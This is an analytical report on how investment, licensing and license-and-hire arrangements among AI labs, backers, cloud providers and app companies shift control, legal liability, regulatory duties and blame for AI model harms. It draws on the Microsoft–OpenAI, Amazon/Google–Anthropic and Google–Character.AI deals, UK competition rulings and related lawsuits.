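# How investment, licensing and branding arrangements shift responsibility for AI model behavior

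## The companies behind a frontier model and the kinds of responsibility they carry

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and it usually involves several companies. One company, the lab, trains the model. The lab may have a backer, a larger technology firm that funds the lab, licenses its model or supplies its computing without owning the lab outright. Other companies run the model on their servers or sell it to the public under their own brand names. When the model harms someone, the company that could have prevented the harm may not be the one that must answer for it. People disagree about how often that happens and whether anyone intends it.

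Public information about these ties is patchy. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps them using news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026, and covers 4,520 organizations after filtering. In one entry, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, gets access to OpenAI's models through a license from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The map leaves out private deals and is most complete near the big model makers, because the search started from 36 of them.

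### One model and its four companies

In an imaginary example, a lab trains a model called Heron with money and chips from a backer. A cloud company runs Heron on its servers and rents out access. An app company rents that access and sells Heron to families as a homework tutor called Mina. This makes Heron a white-label model, meaning that one company made it and another offers it under its own name. Parents who pay for Mina may never have heard of Heron.

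The lab makes the most fundamental choices about the model. It begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text. Meta used more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words) for Llama 3, or roughly 11 trillion words by the estimate in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff study. What the lab puts in or leaves out affects what Heron can later do. The lab then fine-tunes the model, training it further toward preferred behavior. In one common method, people rank several of the model's answers and the lab adjusts the model toward the ones they ranked higher. The lab also runs safety tests, sets baseline rules and normally picks the release date. Some faults are hard to fix anywhere else. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that reproduces sensitive training data, which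 a change to the model itself prevents more reliably than separate safeguards in every product that uses it.

The backer does none of this work, but influences it through money, chips and contract terms. The FTC staff studied three partnerships (Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic) and found that, to varying degrees, they gave the larger firm rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. A backer with such rights might press the lab to have Heron ready for an autumn product launch, or supply fewer chips than the lab wants. Either could leave less time or computing for safety tests, and so affect Heron's behavior. The size of a backer's shareholding is a poor guide to this kind of influence. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes a class of stock that carries no votes except where the law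 requires them, and whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". Such a partner can invest a great deal of money in a lab and have no vote on its directors, so any say it has must come from contracts or from the lab's dependence on it.

The cloud company usually cannot retrain Heron, but it can decide which customers get access, screen questions and answers with its own filters, and cut a customer off. In practice, the backer and the cloud company are often the same firm. For example, Amazon's reported investment in Anthropic had reached $8 billion by late 2024, and Amazon was also Anthropic's primary cloud provider and training partner. Heron's are separate here only because an investor's powers differ from a host's.

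The app company writes Mina's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before anything a child types. These might tell Mina to be brief, to stick to schoolwork, or to keep the conversation going as long as possible. The app company also chooses the age limit and the advertising, and it may fine-tune Heron further if the lab allows that. The app company's instructions rank below the lab's, though. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the lab's baseline rules bind both app developers and users, and the developer's instructions limit what users can do.

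One company often cannot see what another has added. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organization in the chain can insert prompts that significantly alter a model's behavior, and that deployers and users further along will often not know about them. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a supplier may also keep what it knows about a risk confidential, or may not realize that it has created one. Some risks arise only when different companies' components are combined, so they stay hidden until someone uses the finished system. An app company can therefore be in charge of a product whose dangers it has no good way to discover.

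### Control, liability, regulatory duties and blame

In a case like Heron's, "responsibility" covers at least four things: practical control (the power to change what the model does), legal liability to injured people, duties to regulators, and moral or reputational blame. The four companies share practical control in the way just described, with the lab holding the most. The other three kinds of responsibility don't necessarily fall on the company with the most control.

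Liability to injured people comes mainly from tort, the body of law that lets people sue for money when someone else's wrongful conduct or defective product has hurt them. A claim must be against a particular person or company, and the law treats each company as separate from its owners and business partners, with its own property, contracts and debts. If the app company wrote careless instructions for Mina, an injured family has a claim against that company. The family needs a further ground to sue the lab, and another to sue the backer.

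Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. *Limited Liability*, a guide from the Digital Media Law Project (DMLP), explains that these debts include liability for the unlawful acts of other people who act for the business. The protection also covers a corporation that owns another corporation. In *United States v. Bestfoods et al* (1998), a dispute over who should pay to clean up a chemical plant's waste, the US Supreme Court treated it as a general principle that a parent corporation is not liable for its subsidiary's acts. The court also described two ways a parent can still be liable. A court may "pierce the veil", setting limited liability aside and making the owners pay, when someone has misused the corporate form, most notably for fraud. A parent can also be liable for what it does itself, for instance if it ran the plant's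 waste disposal. A backer with a minority stake is further from the harm than a parent company, but it too can be liable for its own conduct.

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages that a court might award. If the app company has $2 million in cash and insurance and the court awards the family $50 million, the family cannot collect the remaining $48 million unless another defendant also owes it.

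The law sometimes holds more than one party liable for the same harm. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes product liability as making everyone in the chain of sale liable to the injured person, with the court leaving them to sort out who ultimately pays. UK courts can also impose vicarious liability, which makes an employer answer for a wrong that an employee commits. In *The Catholic Child Welfare Society and others v Various Claimants* (2012), a case about abuse at a residential school, the UK Supreme Court held that the religious institute whose members taught there shared liability with the bodies responsible for managing the school. Lord Phillips's reasons for vicarious liability, reprinted in Law & Religion UK's *The Christian Brothers, child abuse and vicarious liability* (2016), include that the employer is more likely to have the means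 to compensate the victim, can be expected to have insured, and had the employee's work done as part of its own business. A model is not an employee, and the case settles nothing about AI partnerships, but it shows that judges have been willing to extend liability beyond the most obvious defendant to whoever benefited and could pay.

Duties to regulators, such as testing, record-keeping and incident reporting, apply before anyone gets hurt, and a fine for breaking them goes to the state, not to a victim. The EU's AI Act assigns these duties by role. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents, uses the Act's definitions, under which a provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market "under its own name or trademark", and a deployer uses a system under its authority. By those definitions, the app company is probably the provider of Mina, and a school that used Mina in class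 would be a deployer. The lab has separate duties as the maker of a general-purpose model, but none of these roles describes an investor.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports a study in which mock jurors divided up the fault for harms involving generative AI. In about a quarter of the usable responses (97 of 389), the jurors assigned some fault to the AI system itself.

One mock juror put 65% of the fault for deleted business data on the AI and declined to blame the company behind it separately. Nobody can collect damages from software, and when the jurors reassigned the AI's share, part of it went to the victim or the user. By contrast, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that people who saw the AI as a cause of the harm still held its developer responsible. They judged the developer much the same whether it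 had ignored its evaluation results for profit or had never run the evaluations. However, they rated the human user's part in the harm lower when the scenario included a developer.

### A test for displacement

Displacement of responsibility, in the corporate sense, means that the duty to answer for harm falls on a party with less control, knowledge or money than another party that benefits. The phrase has an older use in psychology, where Albert Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, applied it to people who do harm under orders and do not feel responsible because they see their actions as the authority's doing. He also described authorities who deliberately stay uninformed so that nobody can blame them. The corporate sense concerns who has to answer and pay, regardless of what anyone feels, and it can apply to a deal that nobody designed to shift responsibility.

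Responsibility for a harm has been displaced if the company that must answer for it has less control, knowledge or money than another company that profits from the product. An analyst can test for this by taking one particular harm and listing who could have prevented it, who knew of the danger or could easily have found out, who earns money from the product, and who could afford to pay. The analyst then lists separately who must actually answer to injured people, to regulators and to the public.

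Suppose Mina advises a child to stop taking a prescribed medicine, the child falls ill, and the family can recover money only from the app company. The cause might be a careless system prompt that told Mina to answer health questions confidently. Or it might be a fault in Heron that the lab found in testing but did not disclose because the backer was pressing for a release date.

| | Careless system prompt | Known fault in Heron |
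|---|---|---|
| Could have prevented the harm | App company | Lab, and perhaps the backer |
| Knew of the danger | App company | Lab, and the backer if it saw the test results |
| Earns money from Mina | All four companies | All four companies |
| Could pay $50 million | Backer and cloud company | Backer and cloud company |
| Must pay the family | App company | App company |

The careless prompt is mostly a case of ordinary specialization. Companies divide up work because each gets better at its own part, which is how Cen and colleagues explain why AI supply chains exist. The app company took on the job of instructing Mina, and with it the duty to do that job properly. The known fault is a case of displacement, because the duty stayed with the app company while the control and the knowledge were elsewhere.

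Even the case of the careless prompt involves a gap in money. That gap alone is weak evidence of anything unusual, since every small firm with a rich shareholder or supplier has one, and limited liability creates it by design. It matters a great deal to a family that goes unpaid. But a gap in control or knowledge is more serious in one respect, because the company held responsible could not have acted differently, so making it pay does little to prevent the next accident.

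*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would similarly make each participant liable for the layer of the system it controls. A downstream company would not be responsible for layers it cannot control merely because it is recorded as the owner of the finished system. Some harms, however, arise from more than one layer. If Heron's fault appeared only in combination with Mina's prompt, two companies belong on the table's first line, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* calls it "doctrinally incoherent" to allocate responsibility for the whole to one of them. Private contracts complicate the test further. The lab may have promised to reimburse the app company for claims, which would move the money back toward the party in control, or the app company may have promised to reimburse the lab.

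### Ordinary reasons for the deals

Companies have reasons for these arrangements that are unrelated to liability, most plainly the cost of developing models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected the figure to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Microsoft's capital spending was $19 billion in one quarter of 2024, nearly all of it on cloud and AI. The FTC staff, who collected these figures, also cited reports that some developers had waited months for servers with AI chips. At the time of their study, Amazon, Google and Microsoft did not sell the AI chips they had designed, so a lab that wanted to use those chips had to rent them through the designer's cloud. A young company facing these costs and constraints needs a rich partner, regardless of liability.

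Skilled people are also scarce. A large firm can get an experienced team at once through a license-and-hire deal, in which it licenses a startup's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company itself. Google made such a deal with the chatbot company Character.AI.

Partnerships also limit what a backer can lose if a lab fails. The FTC staff found that the agreements required labs to spend a large portion of the investment on the backer's cloud services, and suggested that backers may use this circular spending to reduce their potential losses. These are losses on the investment, not from injured users' claims, although limited liability gives backers some protection against both.

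Merger rules can also influence how a deal is structured. US law requires companies to notify the competition authorities before certain large mergers and acquisitions, and a backer may prefer a license or a minority stake because it expects less scrutiny than for a full purchase. That expectation can be wrong. The UK's competition authority opened inquiries into Microsoft's deal with the startup Inflection and into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, though it later closed all three. In 2021 Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, worried about loopholes that let technology acquisitions "fly under the radar". Even if a firm arranged a deal to avoid a merger review, showing that it also meant to escape claims from injured users would take separate evidence, such as internal documents about the deal.

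## Minority investments with contractual rights

A technology firm can gain a say in an AI lab without buying it. In an arm's-length partnership, the two remain separate companies, but the firm takes a minority stake in the lab and signs contracts with it. Those contracts may let the firm hear about the lab's decisions early, sell the lab's models, use its technology or supply most of its computing. Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic take this form.

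The FTC staff study of January 2025 provides the best view of the early contracts. The agency had ordered all five companies to hand over documents, so the staff could read contracts and internal papers that outsiders had never seen. Because they had to protect trade secrets, they named companies mostly where the facts were already public, and otherwise wrote that "at least one" partnership had a certain term. The study is therefore much more useful for learning what such deals contain than for learning which backer holds which right.

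### The terms of the early deals

The staff could identify the companies when describing ownership. Public reports at the time put Microsoft's total investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares. The staff knew of no public disclosure of exactly what Microsoft owned, though OpenAI had reportedly capped the profit it would allocate to Microsoft at $92 billion. Press reports also described revenue sharing in all three deals, which gives the cloud company income from the lab's model sales. Internal documents confirmed revenue sharing in more than one deal, but the public version of the staff's report does not identify which deals.

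A board seat gives an investor a more direct say, since directors approve budgets and make the largest decisions. An observer can attend board meetings but not vote. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI until July 2024, and a spokesperson said that Microsoft would keep receiving information afterwards. One person also sat on both companies' boards at the same time for more than three years. In at least one unnamed partnership, the cloud company's executives could consult with or advise the lab, and in at least one, the cloud company received advance notice of important decisions. The staff noted that companies had used these rights to very different degrees.

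An exclusivity term stops a lab from offering its backer's rivals what it offers the backer. OpenAI made Microsoft its only cloud provider in 2019, and the companies reaffirmed this in 2023. A parity term is milder and requires the lab to treat the backer's cloud as well as its own service. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model on its own before launching it on its partner's cloud, and could not keep a substantially better model for its direct customers. One cloud company asked for parity in release dates, features, prices, marketing and the pay of sales staff.

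The labs promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud, at least $3 billion on Google's and unspecified billions on Microsoft's. One cloud company said publicly that separate teams had negotiated its investment and its cloud contract, but FTC staff found that the documents suggested several companies saw the two as linked. One cloud company reasoned that it could resell the servers or use them itself if the lab ran out of money.

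Several partnerships gave the backer access to some of the lab's core technology, and some included the right to test or sell it. At least one let employees of one company work inside the other's teams, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Another document described a wish to have senior engineers help the partner with fine-tuning and model training. At least one backer could also use its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Such terms can let a backer learn a great deal about a model, perhaps including its faults, without owning any voting shares.

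### Microsoft and OpenAI since October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors. After the change, Microsoft held a stake of about 27%, then worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI has sold more shares since, so the percentage is probably lower now. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts.

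In a minority investment, the license matters more to a model's behavior than the stake does. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run to 2032, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end sooner. OpenAI's statement of the terms excludes model architecture, weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model outputs), and the code for running and fine-tuning models from "research IP", so Microsoft keeps its rights to them. On paper, this gives Microsoft everything it needs to run an OpenAI model and train it further by itself, though the full contract may contain limits that the summary leaves out. The same terms freed Microsoft to pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people) alone or with OpenAI's competitors.

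Microsoft and OpenAI revised their deal again in April 2026. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that it also stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resells. New OpenAI products still launch on Azure, according to Quartz (2026), but OpenAI can now sell its full range through any cloud.

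The exclusivity had caused legal trouble before it ended. The *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft was considering suing OpenAI and Amazon over the two companies' $50 billion cloud agreement. ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, alleging that it undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge refused to send the claims to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim.

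In *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, Bishop (2026) found from Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026. That was about 11% of Microsoft's total, and more than Microsoft made from Xbox or from search and advertising. At this scale, the two companies depend on each other. Microsoft could hurt OpenAI by withholding computing, but it would be hurting one of its largest customers.

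### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made public much that its backers had never disclosed. According to DatacenterDynamics, legal filings in 2025 first revealed that Google owned 14% of the company, could not own more than 15%, and had no voting rights, board seat or board observer. Amazon reported its gains on Anthropic but not its percentage stake, which Fortune (2026) estimated was in the mid-to-high teens. Amazon's quarterly filing did show that it bought $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting preferred stock in the spring of 2026, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*.

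Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that the final prospectus puts Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, both without voting rights. By then Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, far more than the sums in the FTC study. At the offer price, their shares were worth about $308 billion.

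The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. Shareholders with votes elect the other three, and the founders hold 50.1% of those votes through a single special share. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the rest belong to holders of ordinary shares. Amazon, one of Anthropic's backers, holds 1.94 billion shares but has no vote in electing directors. According to Anthropic's registration statement, the backers' shares generally gain a vote when they sell them to an unaffiliated buyer.

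Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. They can convert only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12%. Amazon could have waived this limit for the listing but did not. (The limit presumably uses a different share count from the 14.6% figure.) If all the notes converted, Amazon would own 23.6%. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that when the notes fall due, Amazon can choose to recover money by paying Anthropic less under their other contracts. This option protects Amazon's loans but gives Amazon no say over Claude, Anthropic's model.

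Conditions on future funding bear more directly on the lab's decisions. In an April 2026 agreement, Amazon offered Anthropic up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as the two companies reach milestones for computing capacity. Google offered up to $20 billion more, of which $10 billion remained after it bought shares at the listing. Part of Google's offer depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google may defer the money if revenue falls short. A revenue target gives a lab another reason not to hold back a product. It is hard to judge how strong that reason is, because Anthropic redacted the revenue targets in the contracts it filed (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets in the past, and it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, so it could probably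 do without Google's remaining $10 billion.

Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. It must pay any shortfall, with some exceptions, and can leave the agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and does not fix the breach. Across all its suppliers, about $70.7 billion was due in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion.

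The backers are also Anthropic's sales channel. Amazon says more than 100,000 organizations run Claude on Bedrock, its service for renting models, and it supplies the computing cluster on which Anthropic is building future versions. Sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and, Lichtenberg reports, about 44% between January and September 2026. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic generally signs the contract with the customer itself and pays the cloud company a fee. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that these firms may prioritize their own computing needs or those of rival labs they have invested in. Zinner fairly points out that a supplier can have such power over a customer without having used it.

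The pairs have also become less exclusive. Microsoft bought Anthropic shares at the listing, and Amazon agreed in February 2026 to buy shares in OpenAI. Boardroom Alpha's *Equity Commitment* reproduces Amazon's letter, which names a Nevada subsidiary as the buyer and Amazon as guarantor of its obligations. OpenAI could therefore seek payment from Amazon if the subsidiary failed to pay for the shares. Amazon has made no such promise to people injured by ChatGPT. Large firms often invest through subsidiaries, so the structure is not evidence that Amazon wanted to avoid those people's claims.

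The public record still has gaps. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared an amended version of Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and counted 18 ties between Anthropic and those partners. Both sides named the tie in only four cases, which included Amazon's but none of Google's.

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
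| Investment reported by January 2025 | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Latest disclosed stake | About 27% (October 2025) | 14.6% (November 2026) | 13.4% (November 2026) |
| Who chooses the lab's directors | OpenAI Foundation | Trust elects four, voting shareholders three; Amazon has no vote | Trust elects four, voting shareholders three; Google has no vote |
| Lab's cloud commitment | $250 billion more, agreed in October 2025 | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | About $121.3 billion or more by July 2033 |
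| Conditions on further funding | None disclosed | Computing capacity milestones | Revenue targets and conditions in computing contracts |
| Rights to the models | License to 2032, including weights and fine-tuning code | Sells Claude on Bedrock | Sells Claude on Vertex AI |
| Exclusive right to sell | Ended in April 2026 | None | None |
| UK merger decision | Material influence, but not control | Deal too small to review | No material influence |

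### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by then, but it had no board seat or vote, and it heard the news only shortly before the public did. Microsoft had no formal right to reverse the decision.

Within three days, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, a new AI research group at Microsoft. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them and saying that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. On November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Microsoft got its observer seat after the crisis, so it had influence over OpenAI before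 it had that formal right.

Microsoft's contracts help to explain how it could do this. A board that dismisses a chief executive assumes that the company can carry on without that person. That assumption looked much weaker once the staff could move together to a firm that already had the servers and a license to the technology. The FTC staff quote Nadella as saying publicly that week, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." He was negotiating at the time and had good reason to make Microsoft's position sound as strong as possible.

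Many employees were loyal to Altman, and many stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and was in doubt without him. They might have forced his return even if Microsoft had stayed quiet. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that Microsoft helped decide who ran the lab despite having no votes. The episode is not evidence that Microsoft directed how OpenAI trained or tested its models.

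### What the UK competition authority decided

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to classify this sort of influence under UK merger law, which has three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, where one company can materially affect another's policy, including its commercial strategy. More than 25% of the votes is usually enough, since that can block important shareholder resolutions, but the CMA may also find material influence in a smaller stake combined with board seats, expertise or financial ties. The next level is de facto control, where one company decides the other's policy in practice without a majority of votes. The highest is a controlling interest, which normally means a majority. The CMA can review a deal that creates any of these, or one that moves a company up a level, if the business is also large enough.

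In September 2024 the CMA found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic did not meet the size test, because Anthropic's UK turnover was not above £70 million and the two companies did not together reach a 25% share of any relevant supply in the UK. It therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. In November 2024 it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

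The Microsoft case took longest, and ended in March 2025. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained de facto control. It had looked at Microsoft's part in Altman's return and at changes in early 2025 that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft's computing. Without a move to de facto control, the CMA had no new merger to review, and the deadline for reviewing the influence Microsoft gained in 2019 had long passed. Joel Bamford, the CMA official in charge of mergers, warned against reading the decision as a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns.

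The CMA has therefore found that a backer could materially influence a frontier lab without a majority of its votes. That finding concerned commercial policy, so it does not make Microsoft liable for ChatGPT's output, and courts and AI laws apply their own tests. The Anthropic decisions came before the stakes and commitments of 2026, and with $16.3 billion of revenue in half a year, the company might well pass the size test today.

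### Which rights could change what a model does

Heron, the imaginary model behind the homework tutor Mina, illustrates how these rights differ. Suppose the lab finds in October that Heron sometimes encourages children to diet dangerously, the lab wants two more months to fix the fault, and the lab's backer has every right described above.

The license to the weights and the fine-tuning code gives the backer the most direct power. The backer could train the fault out of its own copy of Heron, or introduce a new one, and the lab might not know. It has much the same practical control over that copy as a lab would, so it would be odd to treat it as a mere investor. The backer's engineers inside the lab can also affect the model if they help to train it. If they only observe, they still matter to responsibility, because the backer may learn of the fault through them before the public does.

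With consultation rights and advance notice, the backer can argue for a quick release or for more testing, but it can't forbid the delay. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, set up a joint board to review the safety of some releases. A parity term could make a cautious launch harder. The lab might want to try the repaired Heron on its own service first, where it can watch closely for problems, but the term would require it to launch on the backer's cloud at the same time.

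Terms on computing and conditional funding have a less direct effect. The repair requires chips, which the backer may have promised to someone else. Two months without Heron's sales might make the lab miss a revenue target, which could let the backer defer its next payment. Neither term is about safety, but both could make the lab's managers less willing to wait.

The remaining rights (non-voting shares, revenue shares, caps on ownership and the option to convert a loan) affect what the backer earns from Heron, and so how much it would like an early release, but they give it no way to get one. The cloud-spending commitment gives it no say either, though it adds to the pressure on the lab because the lab owes the same minimum whether or not Heron is on sale.

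## Licensing the technology and hiring the team: Google and Character.AI

A minority investor needs the lab to keep operating, but in a license-and-hire deal the large firm leaves the company behind with its users, debts and any lawsuits. Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI is unusually well documented because wrongful death suits and a bankruptcy put much of the company's history into court records.

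### How the deals work

Suppose a large firm wants to hire the people who built Heron. It pays Heron's lab $1 billion for a non-exclusive license to the model's weights and code, so the lab can keep using Heron and license it to others. The firm also hires the founders and 30 of the lab's 100 staff, and the lab agrees not to sue over their departure. The lab's directors then pass $900 million of the fee to shareholders through a share buyback or dividend. The founders usually own a lot of shares, so they get a large part of that money as well as new jobs.

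The lab now has $100 million, the remaining staff, the brand and the users, along with all its old liabilities. If Heron injured a child the year before the deal, the family's claim is still against the lab, which is much poorer than it was on the day the fee arrived. The large firm bought no shares and took on none of the lab's liabilities, so the family would need a separate ground for suing it.

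An ordinary takeover would probably have left the family better off, though this depends on its form. In a full merger, the surviving company takes on the debts of the company it absorbs. If the firm had bought the lab's shares and run it as a subsidiary, only the lab would owe the debts, but it would own its technology and the firm would have a reason to keep it solvent. US courts can also make the buyer of a company's assets responsible for that company's debts if the buyer is really the same business under a new name. That is harder to argue when the old company still runs the same app.

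The main deals vary a good deal. The sums below come mostly from press reports, because the companies rarely publish them.

| Deal | Reported payment | Who moved | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Two co-founders and most of the staff | The company and its chatbot, Pi |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | About $330 million | The chief executive, other co-founders and part of the team | A small company with a new chief executive |
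| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and several key staff | The app, its users and most of the staff |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and some researchers | The coding product, its customers and most of the staff |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | About $20 billion | The founder, the president and other staff | The company and its cloud service |

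The companies left behind don't all fail. Another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf within days, and Inflection turned to selling to businesses. Groq designs chips and does not train frontier models, so its deal is evidence that the structure has spread beyond AI labs.

### The UK ruling on Inflection

The CMA had to decide whether Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger, since Microsoft had bought no shares and Inflection was still in business. Under UK law, a merger happens when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and part of a business's activities can count as an enterprise. In September 2024 the CMA concluded that Inflection's team, with its know-how and the license to Inflection's technology, was an enterprise that had passed to Microsoft, so the CMA could review the deal as a merger. It cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had few UK users and its loss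 was unlikely to weaken competition much.

Germany's competition authority took a similar view that November. It considered the deal a merger in substance but could not review it because Inflection had done too little business in Germany.

These decisions make it harder to use a license-and-hire deal to avoid merger review. They don't help someone with a claim against the startup, because Inflection still had all its earlier liabilities.

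### From LaMDA to Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas were Google engineers who worked on LaMDA, an early chatbot model. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarized their history from a bereaved mother's complaint. The court had to assume at that stage that her allegations were true, and it made no findings about them.

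According to the complaint, the two engineers wanted to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had expressed concern that people would read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Google still encouraged the two engineers to stay and keep developing the technology. They allegedly began work on their startup while at Google and left in November 2021 to found Character Technologies, which launched Character.AI about a year later. The app lets users talk to "characters", such as fictional heroes or celebrities, and create their own.

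The complaint also suggests, "on information and belief", that Google engineers invented and first built the startup's model at Google. Plaintiffs use this phrase for claims they believe but cannot yet prove directly.

The most serious allegation by the mother's lawyers is that the startup's purpose was to let Google's engineers develop a product that Google's own safety rules would have blocked, while keeping Google's name off it. Shazeer gave this some support in a 2023 interview, saying there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". The remark is good evidence of why Shazeer left, but much weaker evidence that Google planned the arrangement. Such a plan is also hard to reconcile with the complaint's own account that Google urged the engineers to stay. The evidence would look much the same if Google had simply turned down a risky product and then lost the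 frustrated engineers.

In 2023, investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz put $150 million into Character.AI at a valuation of $1 billion. In May of that year, Character.AI became a customer of Google's cloud, which supplied the chips that ran its model, and Google received a convertible note in exchange. By mid-2023, Google was therefore Character.AI's supplier and had a financial interest in its success.

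On August 2, 2024, Character.AI announced that Google would pay $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive license to its model. Google rehired Shazeer and De Freitas, took on several other key employees and gave up its convertible note. The defendants told the court in April 2025 that Google was still the only licensee.

### Where the $2.7 billion went

Character.AI had about $59.4 million in the bank when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to the company's first motions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*). That is about 2% of what Google had paid two years earlier.

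The company cannot have spent most of the rest on running its app. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures that the news site 404 Media reported from a court declaration by chief executive Colin Adams. Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. From January to August 2026, it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on employees.

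At those rates, computing cost Character.AI about $245 million from August 2024 to August 2026. Even if its monthly wage bill before 2026 was twice its 2026 level, computing and wages totaled roughly $350 million, or 13% of the license fee, before counting any revenue. Legal bills and settlements would have to exceed $2 billion to account for the rest of the fee.

The most likely explanation is that shareholders received most of the money. Press reports in 2024 said the deal bought out investors at a valuation of about $2.5 billion, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from it. Such payouts are normal when investors sell a successful company, but Character.AI stayed open, with millions of young users and a product that was already losing money. Keeping a tenth of the fee, $270 million, could have covered about two and a half years of losses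 at the company's 2026 rate of $8 million to $9 million a month.

Creditors might recover that money through a court order requiring shareholders to return it. A court can order this if the company received no fair value for the payment and either was insolvent at the time or was left with too little capital for its business. The federal Bankruptcy Code generally covers payments made within two years before a bankruptcy filing, and Character.AI announced the Google deal two years and ten weeks before it filed. State laws, which creditors can also use in a bankruptcy, generally cover the previous four years.

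Character.AI was short of cash and had been looking for a buyer for more than a year, so the ten-week gap is not evidence of planning. A claim for the money would also be hard to win, because the company survived for over two years after the deal, which suggests it was solvent when it made the payouts.

### The lawsuits and settlements

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. She alleged that Sewell became addicted to the app, had romantic and sexual exchanges with characters, and confided in one that posed as a licensed therapist. Families in Texas, Colorado and New York brought similar suits over harm to their children.

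Google's license-and-hire deal can't have contributed to Sewell's death, because he died five months before Google licensed the model and hired the founders. He had begun using the app a month before Google's cloud agreement. The license-and-hire deal matters to Garcia's case mainly because it may suggest how close the companies already were, and because it changed how much money Character.AI would have when it came to pay.

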